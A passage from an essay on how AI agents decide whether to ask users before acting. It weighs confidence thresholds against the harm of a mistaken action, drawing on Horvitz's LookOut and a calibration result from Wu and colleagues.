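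Developers have to make these guesses anyway. If an agent deletes promotions without asking, someone has assumed that few users will mind or that the loss won't matter much. Horvitz pointed out that designers or users can directly set the thresholds for asking and acting, but that these thresholds still imply values for the outcomes. LookOut's users could change either threshold. Once a developer writes the assumptions down, other people can criticize them and test them against what users do.

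Many decisions also don't require precise numbers. Adding a label to an email does so little harm that the agent can go ahead on almost any reasonable estimate, while it should ask before sending a resignation letter even if it is nearly certain the user wants it sent. And if p is close to a threshold, the options on either side have almost the same value, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

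Developers can also check estimates of p. If Wu and colleagues' program is right 94.4% of the time when it is very confident that the user would say yes, then acting without asking an attentive user makes sense only when the possible harm is less than about 18 times the burden of the question. An agent might then be justified in sharing someone's taste in films without asking, but not their bank details.

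The reply is weakest for rare disasters, where a small error in a tiny probability can change the answer completely. A fixed requirement to ask is safer in those cases, and the software should enforce it regardless of the agent's confidence.
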